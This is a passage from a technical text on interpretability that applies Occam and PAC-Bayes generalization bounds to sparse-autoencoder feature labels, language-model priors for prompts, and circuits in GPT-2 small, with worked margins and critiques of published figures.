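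There are too many long formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. The theorem still holds for whatever formula the search returns, but the corollary holds only for the formula with the highest score on the sample. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that always finds that formula, and showed that beam search had missed it for 9%, 23% and 39% of neurons in three image classifiers. For those neurons, the average loss in IoU was between 0.002 and 0.004. The corollary holds for beam search if this loss is added to its $2r$, and at ordinary sample sizes the loss is small compared with the margins.

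### A million features at once

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system for labelling features at that scale. If each label has its own 95% guarantee, up to 50,000 guarantees in a million can be expected to fail. Someone who looks for the most striking labels is likely to find some of these failures.

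For all the guarantees to hold at once, the researcher divides $\delta$ by the number of features as well as the number of concepts. For a million features, this adds $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats, to the logarithm in the margin. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, the accuracy margin rises from 0.023 to 0.035. About 23,000 inputs would bring it back to 0.023, and the same inputs can be used for every feature because the union bound does not require the features' scores to be independent. For 16 million features, the margin on the original 10,000 inputs is 0.037. A researcher who chose one feature before seeing any scores does not need to divide by the number of features.

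The rarity of features is a much bigger obstacle than their number. An IoU margin of 0.1 requires about 530 inputs on which the feature or its label is active if one feature is being labeled, and about 1,220 per feature if a million are. If only one input in 10,000 qualifies, finding 1,220 takes a sample of about 12 million. Precision is easier to measure, because the researcher can run the model on a large body of text and check for the concept in only a random selection of the passages on which the feature fires. But a label can have perfect precision and still be too broad, as "animals" would be for a feature that fires only on dogs.

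## Free-text feature labels with a language model as the prior

A fixed list of concepts leaves out most of what a feature might respond to. Automated labelling systems therefore let a language model write the label as a phrase or sentence, so any string of text is a possible label. At eight bits per character, "mentions of rivers" takes 144 bits, which gives a margin of 0.227 with 1,000 passages. A language model can provide a much shorter code for ordinary phrases, because it assigns a probability to every string and gives these phrases far more probability than random characters.

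### From token probabilities to a margin

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, it gives each possible next token a probability. The prior weight of a label with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ is the product of these probabilities:

$$P(e)=\prod_{j=1}^{T}p(t_j\mid \text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{j-1}).$$

The prompt is any text placed before the label, and the last token is a marker that ends the label. Language-model software usually reports natural logarithms, so the description length comes out in nats, as a sum over the tokens. The Occam bound is then

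$$R(e)\le r(e)+\sqrt{\frac{-\sum_j\ln p(t_j\mid\text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a model generating the label "mentions of rivers" one token at a time gives "mentions" a probability of 0.02, "of" 0.9, "rivers" 0.001 and the end marker 0.3. The four tokens then take 3.9, 0.1, 6.9 and 1.2 nats, which total 12.1 nats, or 17.5 bits. The margin for 1,000 passages at 95% confidence is 0.087.

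A uniform prior gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so each token takes the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens. The same four-token label takes 41.5 nats, and its margin is 0.149. Four random tokens would also take 41.5 nats, whereas a language model would give most such strings a far longer description.

A label's probability must include the probability of the end marker, so that all labels together have a total weight of at most 1, as Kraft's inequality requires. Without the marker, the labels of each length would already have a total weight of 1, so the total over all lengths would exceed 1. If the tokeniser could split a label in several ways, the researcher can use the probability of any one split. This slightly understates the label's weight, so the bound stays valid.

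### What the researcher must fix beforehand

The model, its prompt and its settings determine the prior. These settings include the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. The researcher has to fix all of these, as well as the judge and its instructions, before seeing the evaluation sample. Companies sometimes update hosted models without changing their names, so a stored copy of an open model is safer. Some sampling settings exclude all but the most likely tokens, which gives many labels a prior weight of zero and makes the bound for them infinite.

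One model can write the labels and a different one can serve as the prior. A researcher who tries three judges on the evaluation sample and keeps the best can treat the choice of judge as part of the explanation, which adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats.

The evaluation passages should not be in the training data of the prior model or the judge either. The researcher can ensure this by using text written after the training cutoffs of the explained model, the prior and the judge.

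### Where the method comes from

Akinwande and colleagues introduced language-model priors of this kind for the class prompts of CLIP, an image classifier. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and does the same with one text prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog". It predicts the class whose prompt best matches the image. The set of prompts therefore defines the classifier, and the classifier's error rate plays the role that disagreement plays for feature labels. The same theorem applies to feature labels, with the judge in place of CLIP.

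Their search imitates an overeager prompt engineer. It extends the prompts one token at a time, tries all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary at each step, and keeps the one with the lowest error on the training images. The prior is LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. It plays no part in the basic search and enters only when they calculate the bound, at 99% confidence. For the larger of two CLIP models, the results include:

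| Data set | Prompts | Training error | Test error | Bound, LLaMA-7B prior | Bound, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Greedy search | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.128 |
| CIFAR-100 | Greedy search | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.266 | 0.471 |
| ImageNet | Handcrafted | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.448 |

Working backwards from the CIFAR-10 bounds gives a description length of about 143 nats for the ten prompts together under LLaMA-7B. Under the uniform prior it is 1,081 nats, which corresponds to ten tokens per prompt. If the prompts had ten tokens each, their description length under LLaMA-7B was 1.4 nats per token, which is low for prompts found by a search that ignores grammar. According to the paper, adding LLaMA-7B's probabilities to the search criterion barely improved the prompts' coherence. The prompts may have been shorter, since the uniform bounds for handcrafted prompts also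 match ten tokens per class.

The published figures use an early form of McAllester's bound, although the posterior is a single set of prompts. With the same 143 nats, the sharper form of the Occam bound lowers the CIFAR-10 bound from 0.063 to about 0.036, close to the test error of 0.028. It lowers the ImageNet bound only from 0.319 to 0.312, because the gain is small when the error rate is high.

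With only 20 training images per class, or 200 in all, the CIFAR-10 bound is 0.634. This is informative, since guessing among ten classes gives an error of 0.9, but it is far above the test error of 0.138. The uniform prior gives a vacuous bound of 1.675. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image representation had a test error of only 0.038, but its bound was 2.591. Using a short description made the guarantee possible here but reduced accuracy.

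Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Training and test accuracy fell together, so the search could not fit the noise. One could run a similar check on feature labels by shuffling the record of which passages make the feature fire, repeating the whole search, and scoring the best label. Any score above chance on the shuffled data would come from the search fitting noise.

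The bounds for CLIP prompts depend on CLIP already containing a good classifier that a short prompt can select. A language-model judge plays a similar role for feature labels. It can already recognize river names, so the label need not list them, and because the judge is fixed, this ability adds nothing to the description length. The image results do not show whether accurate feature labels are usually probable English phrases.

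### Hate-speech prompts with 160 examples

Feature labels are often scored on far fewer examples than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get informative bounds from small samples by giving the language model used as the prior a separate prompt. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contain hate speech. An automatic procedure repeatedly edited the classification prompt, in most runs to minimise the bound at 90% confidence.

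They compared three prior prompts. One was empty. The "informative" one, written by hand, said that a prompt for hate-speech detection would follow. They optimised the third, "learned" prompt to make four prompts from an earlier search more probable. The last column below gives each bound recalculated as if every prompt had been tested on 160 examples.

| Classification prompt | Prior prompt | Length in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound |
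|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" | Empty | 39.6 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.818 |
| The same | Informative | 26.9 | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.644 |
| A 30-word question, chosen for accuracy | Informative | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.953 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | Empty | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.734 |
| "Is this hate speech?" | Informative | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 |
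| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Learned | 28.9 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.587 |

In the first two rows, adding a short statement of the task as context shortens the description of the same question by 12.6 nats, or 18 bits. The prompt with the best bound takes 25 bits to describe, compared with 160 at eight bits per character.

The 30-word question had the lowest training error but a higher test error than the two prompts optimised for the bound with a non-empty prior. This would support including description length in a search, but Madras and colleagues caution that the 95% intervals of all the test errors overlap.

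**Does a sample of 160 reproduce the bounds?** The formula in the paper is

$$R\le r+\sqrt{2rC}+2C,\qquad C=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $n=160$, it gives 0.61 for "Is this hate speech?", not 0.468. If the last term is $C$ instead of $2C$, it gives 0.469, and all the other bounds in the table agree to within about 0.001. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the factor of 2. This does no harm, because the bound is valid without it. The Seeger–Maurer theorem gives $\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)\le C$. For $R>r>0$, let $v=\ln(R/r)$. Then

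$$C\ge \mathrm{kl}(r\|R)\ge R-r-rv\ge \tfrac12 rv^2,$$

where the last step uses $e^v\ge 1+v+v^2/2$. So $rv\le\sqrt{2rC}$, and $R\le r+rv+C\le r+\sqrt{2rC}+C$.

The theorem also assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but the search tests promising prompts on more examples, so a prompt's sample size depends on its own results. The bounds before adjustment match sizes of 40, 80, 120 and 160. If a prompt's examples are independent draws and these are the only possible sizes, dividing $\delta$ equally among the four sizes makes the bound valid and adds $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats.

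The paper says that the four prompts used for the learned prior came from an earlier run on the same task, but not whether that run used different examples. Its theorem requires the prior to depend on only part of the data, and subtracts that part from the sample size. Unless the earlier run used separate examples, the bound of 0.587 is not guaranteed to hold. The best bound, 0.468, is unaffected because it uses the handwritten prior.

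The paper mentions no correction for choosing among the three priors. A reader who picks the smallest bound in the table is choosing a prior after seeing the data. Giving each prior a weight of one-third in a combined prior adds 1.1 nats and raises the bound from 0.468 to 0.480. Also correcting for sample size raises it to 0.494, still slightly better than a coin toss. The sharper form of the Occam bound, with both corrections, gives 0.37.

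### A short label and a long label

The lengths measured by Madras and colleagues can stand in for those of feature labels, which are phrases and sentences of similar size. Let the short label take 17.4 nats, like the four-word question, and the long label 83.3 nats, like the 30-word question. They have about 5 and 40 tokens, which gives the comparison with a uniform prior over 32,000 tokens. The margins at 95% confidence are:

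| Label and prior | Length in nats | 100 passages | 1,000 passages | 10,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, language model | 17.4 | 0.319 | 0.101 | 0.032 |
| Short, uniform | 52 | 0.524 | 0.166 | 0.052 |
| Long, language model | 83.3 | 0.657 | 0.208 | 0.066 |
| Long, uniform | 415 | 1.446 | 0.457 | 0.145 |

In this square-root form, the long label has the smaller bound only if its empirical disagreement is lower by at least 0.337, 0.107 or 0.034, depending on the sample size. The sharper form reduces the bound more for accurate labels, which can reverse the choice. Suppose that on 1,000 passages the short label has a disagreement of 0.12 and the long one 0.04. The square-root bound is lower for the short label (0.221 against 0.248), but the sharper bound is lower for the long one (0.175 against 0.196).

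Current labelling systems score each label on few passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) generates labels of one or two sentences and scores each on 20 passages, the ten on which the feature fires most strongly and ten random ones on which it does not fire. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses ten documents to write a label of at most 20 words and 50 to validate it. The system in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes a one-sentence label and tests it on up to 50 passages where the feature fires and 50 random ones where it does not.

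These systems report rank-based scores such as AUROC, but the bounds for yes-or-no disagreement show how much such samples can support. On a balanced sample, a label with no errors has a guarantee better than a coin toss only if

$$L(e)<n-\log_2(1/\delta),$$

because a useless label would get all $n$ answers right with probability $2^{-n}$, and this has to be smaller than the label's share $\delta\,2^{-L(e)}$. Each correct answer can thus make up for at most one bit of description. At 95% confidence, 20 passages support a perfect label of up to 15.7 bits, 50 passages one of up to 45.7 bits, and 100 passages one of up to 95.7 bits. The short label takes 25 bits and the long one 120. So 20 passages are too few for either, and 100 are still too few for the long one.

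If the system writes a label using passages outside the test set and tests it once, no prior is needed, and the margin is 0.122 for 100 random test passages and 0.274 for 20. The larger margins in the table apply when a researcher revises the label after seeing its score, or generates many labels and keeps the best. Some automated systems do this at every step.

Neither kind of bound applies when the sample is a feature's ten strongest activations, because these are not a random sample of its firings. The label may describe them well and fail on weaker activations, which are usually more common. The system in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* instead samples passages where the feature fires from all four quartiles of activation strength. If the quartiles are equally represented in the sample but not in the feature's firings, the bound applies to the distribution that weights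 the quartiles equally.

Small samples also make scores unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the labelling five times, each time showing the labelling model ten different passages from the 100 with the strongest activations. They scored the labels by detection, in which a judge reads the label and decides which passages make the feature fire. Stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variance in detection scores for one model and 7% for another. Some of the instability comes from the labels, which changed between repetitions, but an accuracy measured on 20 passages also has a standard deviation of up to 0.11 from chance alone.

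Wording mattered much less. When they rephrased each label three times and scored every version on the same passages, differences between features accounted for 82% to 93% of the variance in detection scores. They note that the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may exaggerate the agreement.

This suggests that part of a label's description length comes from wording that makes little difference. A language model divides its probability among "mentions of rivers", "references to rivers" and "text about rivers", and the Occam bound uses only the probability of the chosen version. A PAC-Bayes posterior spread over the paraphrases can combine their probabilities. With 1,000 equally probable paraphrases, this cuts the complexity term by 6.9 nats but adds $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which is 4.1 nats at 1,000 passages. The net gain is small, and the guarantee then applies to a paraphrase drawn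 at random from the posterior.

### Vague labels

Vague labels tend to use frequent words, which the language model considers probable, so their descriptions are short. A label such as "important words" might take fewer nats than "mentions of rivers", but the judge cannot use it to decide which passages to accept and has to guess. The disagreement on a balanced sample then stays near 0.5, however small the margin. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs its judge, in a filtering step, to be "conservative for vague explanations", and gives "things" and "terms" among the examples.

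Labels that are true but too broad are harder to detect. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed the labels that experts wrote for 722 features of two language models. The labels averaged three words, and there were only 235 different ones. "Plural nouns" alone described 101 features in 18 layers. This label omits details that the experts recorded in their notes. Some of the 101 features fired in algebra or in scientific text, and one fired mainly on objects of prepositions.

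The paper measures how well a label identifies its feature by the information the label carries. The average is 6.65 bits, compared with the 9.5 needed to single out one of 722 features. A code based on how often each label occurs in this collection would also use about 6.65 bits for the average label, and only 2.8 for "plural nouns". A prior based on labels from earlier projects could therefore encode short expert labels very efficiently, but it would favour reusing broad ones.

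The bound shows that a label is too broad only if the label fits many of the sampled passages where the feature does not fire. Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns in scientific text, and 60% of the non-firing passages in the sample contain plural nouns. The label "plural nouns" is wrong on all of those, which gives a disagreement of 0.30 on the balanced sample. If the label takes 10 nats, its bound with 1,000 passages is 0.38. "Plural nouns in scientific text" might take 20 nats and have a disagreement of 0.05. Its bound would be 0.16, because the extra 10 nats add only 0.03 to the margin while the disagreement falls by 0.25.

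Random passages do not always reveal that a label is too broad. "Bodies of water" would score almost as well as "rivers" if few of the random passages mention lakes or seas. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds up to 50 harder passages, on which the feature does not fire but a similar feature does. McCann proposes a test with pairs of passages. The feature fires on one passage and a similar feature fires on the other, and the judge must give the first a higher probability. The paper does not try the test on machine-written labels. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as many calls to the judge as ordinary detection.

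The Occam bound also applies to this test, where the input is a pair of passages and the disagreement is 1 if the judge ranks them wrongly. The researcher has to select the similar features using other data and draw the pairs independently. Without such a test, the same label could have a small, valid bound for all 101 features, because a bound on disagreement does not require the label to fit only one feature.

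A judge can also do well without using the label. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), the passages used for scoring often contain structural clues. One common test marks some words in a passage and asks the judge whether the marks fit the label. On the first 50 features the paper examined, simple rules based on the position or number of the marks did better than Llama-3.1-70B as a judge. A bound calculated from such passages may be valid for passages built in the same way, but the disagreement would be low largely for reasons unrelated to the label. Scoring an empty label with the same judge gives a fairer baseline than 0.5.

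### A prior that has seen the feature's top examples

Madras and colleagues' informative prompt described only the task. For feature labels, the prompt can also include passages on which the feature activates strongly. If it contains ten passages about the Danube, the Nile and the Rhine, the language model will give the label "rivers" a high probability.

Suppose the model, given such a prompt, assigns the complete label "mentions of rivers" a probability of 0.05. The label then takes 3.0 nats, compared with 12.1 in the earlier example without passages, and the margin on 1,000 other passages falls from 0.087 to 0.055. If the researcher instead chooses "mentions of rivers and canals" because of the scores, and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.0001, the label takes 9.2 nats and the margin is 0.078.

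The method is valid only if the evaluation sample excludes the passages in the prompt. Language models are very good at continuing a text by copying from it, so if the prompt contained evaluation passages, a label that quotes phrases from them could have a high prior probability. The judge could use those quotes to identify exactly which of the passages make the feature fire, and the label's low disagreement on them would not predict its disagreement on new text.

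The researcher should split the collection before looking for top passages, and look in one part only. Searching the whole collection and then removing the top passages is not quite enough, because the remaining passages have weaker activations and no longer represent the original distribution. Splitting by article is safer than splitting by passage, because two passages from one article often share a topic and are not independent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits by article, using one set for writing labels and another for testing them, each of about 500,000 tokens. It also calculates the quartiles of activation strength from the first set.

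The prompt may also contain labels of other features as examples of the expected style. If researchers chose those labels by their scores on the current evaluation sample, the prior depends on that sample.

The passages that activate a feature most strongly can skew the prior as well as mislead the researcher. A feature that responds to all inland waterways may fire most strongly on famous rivers, and a language model prompted with only those passages may give the label "inland waterways" a lower probability than it would without them. The researcher can limit the damage by averaging, with equal weight, the probabilities the model gives each label with and without the passages. Encoding any label then takes at most 0.7 nats more than it would under whichever of the two priors gives that label the higher probability.

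## Circuits as subsets of a model's connections

A circuit is a list of a model's parts, unlike a feature label, which is a phrase. Proposing a circuit means claiming that these parts are enough to carry out some task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how researchers usually find one. They choose a behaviour and prompts that elicit it, divide the model into components, and disable connections one after another for as long as the model still shows the behaviour.

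The main components of a language model are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Later components can read the output of earlier ones, and each such link is an edge. A circuit is a subset of $k$ of the model's $N$ edges. The decoder runs the model on a prompt but overwrites the signals on all edges outside the circuit. The altered model's answer is the circuit's prediction.

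Some decoders write zeros or average values onto the excluded edges. Conmy and colleagues prefer values recorded on a second prompt that lacks whatever causes the behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. If the start year in the second prompt ends in 01, the values recorded on it don't steer the model away from low numbers.

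### The length of a subset

The simplest code first states $k$ and then picks one of the subsets of that size, all with equal weight:

$$L=\log_2(N+1)+\log_2\binom{N}{k}.$$

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Their circuit for this task, called indirect object identification, contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12 heads).

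The second example is a circuit for the task with the years. Conmy and colleagues' automatic method, ACDC, kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) gives the same rounded total for a graph of 158 nodes, made up of the heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the output. Counting each head's three inputs separately gives exactly 32,491 edges. Using this count instead of 32,000 adds less than two bits to the description of the 68 edges.

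The third is a circuit of the size that Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use in their comparisons. They keep the top 5% of edges, which is about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. Applying the Occam bound to these counts at 95% confidence gives:

| Circuit | Bits for the subset | Bits including $k$ | Margin, 1,000 prompts | Margin, 10,000 prompts | Margin, 100,000 prompts |
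|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 of 144 heads | 95 | 102 | 0.192 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 68 of 32,000 edges | 697 | 712 | 0.498 | 0.158 | 0.050 |
| 1,600 of 32,000 edges | 9,158 | 9,173 | 1.783 | 0.564 | 0.178 |

If the model and the circuit each choose between two names, a useless circuit disagrees with the model about half the time. The margin for the largest circuit is therefore too wide to be informative even with 10,000 prompts, and reducing it to 0.05 would take 1.27 million prompts. The sharper form of the bound barely helps, because it still allows a true disagreement rate of up to 0.47 for a 1,600-edge circuit that never disagreed with the model on 10,000 prompts.

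One more edge adds about 8.9 bits to the description of the 68-edge circuit and 4.2 bits to that of the 1,600-edge circuit. With 10,000 prompts, an edge added to the smaller circuit must remove about ten disagreements to lower the bound, compared with two for the larger circuit. But the larger circuit's margin is already so wide that this lower threshold helps little.

The choice of components matters as much as the size of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues express the indirect-object circuit as 1,041 edges, which takes 6,630 bits to describe and gives a margin of 0.48 with 10,000 prompts. Listing the circuit's heads instead takes 102 bits. This shorter description depends on a convention for which edges go with a head and a decoder that leaves every MLP layer switched on. Wang and colleagues found that the model could not do the task once they disabled all MLP layers after the first. The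 theorem allows a decoder to contain any fixed machinery, but a circuit described this way does not explain what the MLP layers contribute.

The figure of 102 bits also omits the token positions at which Wang and colleagues keep each head. They report that their 26 heads make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position, which implies about 2,400 pairs. Stating that 26 pairs are used, and which ones, takes about 215 bits and raises the margin with 10,000 prompts to 0.087. Naming each position by its role in the sentence, such as "the second mention of the subject", takes fewer bits. With five roles to choose from, the total is 162 bits and the margin is 0.076.

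Wang and colleagues also sort the heads into seven classes by function, such as "name mover heads", which copy the remaining name to the output. The decoder never uses these descriptions, so shuffling them among the heads would not change the bound. The bound supports the claim that these heads suffice, but not the descriptions of what each one does.

### Codes that favour likely circuits

Equal weights give 68 edges scattered across the model the same probability as 68 edges that link a few heads. A code can instead specify the components first and then the edges between them. Suppose the 68 edges connect only 20 of the 156 heads and MLP layers, plus the input and output. Specifying how many components there are and which ones takes 90 bits. At most 693 edges can run between these 22 nodes, and choosing 68 of them takes another 326 bits. The total is 416 bits, compared with 712 under equal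 weights.

Layers can play the same role. If all 26 heads of a circuit lie in six of the 12 layers, naming those layers first shortens the circuit's description from 102 bits to 84. With 10,000 prompts, the margin falls only from 0.061 to 0.055, because the description was already short.

Attribution scores give more specific guidance by estimating how much the model's output would change if the decoder overwrote each edge. A few passes through the model produce scores for all edges. Khadka uses such scores to shortlist 3,000 edges before the search. If the scores come from prompts outside the evaluation sample, the shortlist can also serve as a prior. Choosing 68 edges from it takes 477 bits, including one bit to indicate whether the code uses the shortlist or the full list.

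A finer prior gives each edge $i$ its own probability $q_i$ of belonging to the circuit. The description length of circuit $C$ is then

$$L(C)=\sum_{i\in C}\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}+\sum_{i\notin C}\log_2\frac{1}{1-q_i}.$$

The prior weights of all possible circuits sum to 1, so there is no need to state $k$. Suppose the 100 edges with the highest scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being in the circuit, the next 2,900 have 0.01, and the remaining 29,000 have 0.0001. A circuit with 50 edges from the first group, 16 from the second and two from the third then takes 279 bits. Such a prior gives likely circuits shorter codes, much as a description of the task shortened the prompts of Madras and colleagues.

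If the scores were misleading and all 68 edges came from the lowest group, the description would take 1,050 bits. Averaging this prior with the equal-weight code ensures that no circuit takes more than one bit above its equal-weight length. For the 68-edge circuit, the codes compare as follows:

| Code | Description length | Margin, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All subsets of a given size equal | 712 bits | 0.158 |
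| Shortlist of 3,000 edges | 477 bits | 0.129 |
| Components first, then edges | 416 bits | 0.121 |
| Three inclusion probabilities | 279 bits | 0.099 |
| Size only, from a fixed ranking | 15 bits | 0.026 |

The last row covers the common practice of ranking all edges by their average attribution score and keeping the top $k$, as many discovery methods do. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers generally choose the smallest $k$ that reaches a target score, often 80%, on held-out prompts. If the ranking comes from prompts outside the evaluation sample, that sample determines only $k$. Even a circuit of 1,600 edges then takes 15 bits to specify instead of 9,173. If the circuit's size is also chosen beforehand, such as 5% of edges, no correction is needed.

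Rai and colleagues use 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. For a loss between 0 and 1, the margin on 200 prompts is 0.087 if the circuit's size was fixed in advance and 0.183 if the researcher chose the size using those same prompts. The long descriptions of circuits matter only when the search itself used the evaluation prompts. Researchers rarely need to do this for tasks built from templates, since a script can easily generate new prompts.

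### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches explanations of neural networks, has proposed a related way to score explanations called surprise accounting. It adds the bits needed for the explanation to the bits of surprise left in the behaviour given that explanation. ARC's worked example is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits.

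Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits, and the total is 107. The bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. Pointing out the matching gates takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise.

These figures depend on a reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is assumed to be drawn. ARC assumes that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and that each wire has an even chance of containing a NOT. If there were four equally likely kinds of gate, noticing the final OR would take two bits instead of one. In the discussion of the proposal, ARC's side conceded that the choice of reference class is somewhat arbitrary. They want to allow explanations that combine several reference classes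 or use classes without precise probabilities, and they called the core issue unresolved.

The prior in the Occam bound can be chosen just as freely, but a choice made in advance affects only the width of the margin. However, the bound concerns only predictions. "Always outputs TRUE" is a very short explanation of ARC's example with a disagreement of 0, so it would get an excellent bound without explaining anything about the gates. ARC makes a similar point about minimum description length, which would replace the circuit with a simpler one instead of explaining the original.

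### Scores that the bound can use

The usual measures of a circuit's quality, known as *faithfulness*, need changes to fit the theorem. Wang and colleagues use the logit difference, the raw score the model gives the correct name minus the score it gives the other name. It averages 3.56 for the full model, and their circuit's average differs from this by 0.46. They conclude that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

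A comparison of averages can hide errors that cancel. For example, a circuit might double the model's logit difference on half of the prompts and reduce it to zero on the rest. If the model's average logit difference is the same on both halves, the circuit's overall average matches the model's, even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt. The measure of disagreement in the Occam bound therefore has to compare the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging.

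Rai and colleagues subtract an empty circuit's logit difference from both the circuit's and the full model's, then divide the first result by the second. This ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and if the full model's logit difference is only slightly larger than the empty circuit's, small changes in the sample can change the ratio a lot. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover such a ratio. It is simpler to report the circuit's disagreement next to that of the empty circuit, each with its own margin.

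Conmy and colleagues use the KL divergence to compare the full output distributions of the model and the circuit. It is computed separately for each prompt, as the theorem requires, but it has no upper limit. A researcher could cap it at 5 nats, which would make the margin five times as wide, or 0.30 nats for the 26 heads and 10,000 prompts. The total variation distance between the two distributions needs no cap because it always lies between 0 and 1.

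The simplest bounded loss is 0 if the circuit and the model give the same answer and 1 if they don't. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses this kind of score, and the circuit is expected to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It runs each prompt with values from three other prompts, called donors, and averages the results, so each prompt contributes one number between 0 and 1. The published indirect-object circuit agreed with the model 99% of the time on 100 prompts. Wang and colleagues had published that circuit years earlier, so the bound needs no correction for the search. If the prompts and their donors were independent draws, the sharper form of the bound limits the circuit's true disagreement to 0.056. By the same measure, a published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with the model only 34% of the time.

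The values written onto the excluded edges are part of the decoder, so if they are averages, the researcher should compute them from prompts outside the evaluation sample. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses a separate set of 100 prompts for this. If the values come from donor prompts instead, the theorem's "input" is the prompt together with its donors, and the researcher should draw new donors for each prompt.

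The values carried by connections outside the circuit can be replaced with zeros, averages or donor values. Trying all three on the evaluation sample and keeping the best adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the circuit's description length. Researchers may be tempted to do this because the results can differ greatly. On two tiny models built from known programs, ACDC performed poorly with donor values but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

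### Templates and independent prompts

Wang and colleagues generate their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. If a script picks a template at random for each prompt, the prompts are independent draws and the bound is valid, but only for sentences built from those 15 templates.

For a claim about a wider range of sentences, the templates themselves must be a random sample from that range, and prompts from the same template are no longer independent. The researcher can average the disagreement within each template and treat the averages as the sample, but then $n$ is only 15. The margin is 0.32 even for a circuit fixed in advance, and the bound is vacuous for 26 heads chosen on the same data. Testing on a thousand different sentences from real text would support a much stronger claim than testing on a million prompts built from 15 templates.

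Small changes to a template can alter the model's behaviour considerably. Wang and colleagues' circuit works by detecting which name appears twice, so they repeated the other name by inserting "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the model was almost always right. No one could have predicted this from a sampling bound for the original templates, but knowledge of the mechanism suggested which sentences to try. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

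Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on other variants, using GPT-2 small and two models with seven to eight billion parameters. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They counted a transfer as failed only when the loss exceeded the sampling noise. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither.

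One task was to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found on prompts that asked about the first object scored 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. Pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in both directions still had a median overlap of 45%, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. Two random sets that each contained 5% of the model's edges would overlap by about 3%. Many of the failures therefore probably reflect mechanisms that differ in part but also have a large part in common.

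Adding the other variants to the sample gives a guarantee for the mixture, but the circuit may not be a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with addition and found a faithful circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found on each task alone scored close to 0 on the other task. The mixed circuit largely combined these two, with 28% of its edges belonging to both, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit.

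A researcher who knows the variants can require a separate guarantee for each, which rules out a circuit that does well on average but badly on one variant. With eight variants and 200 test prompts for each, the union bound raises the margin for a circuit fixed in advance from 0.087 to 0.113. If the variants are unknown, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores and finding one circuit per group. For the Occam bound, the explanation would then include all the circuits and the rule that assigns a new prompt to a group.

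### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

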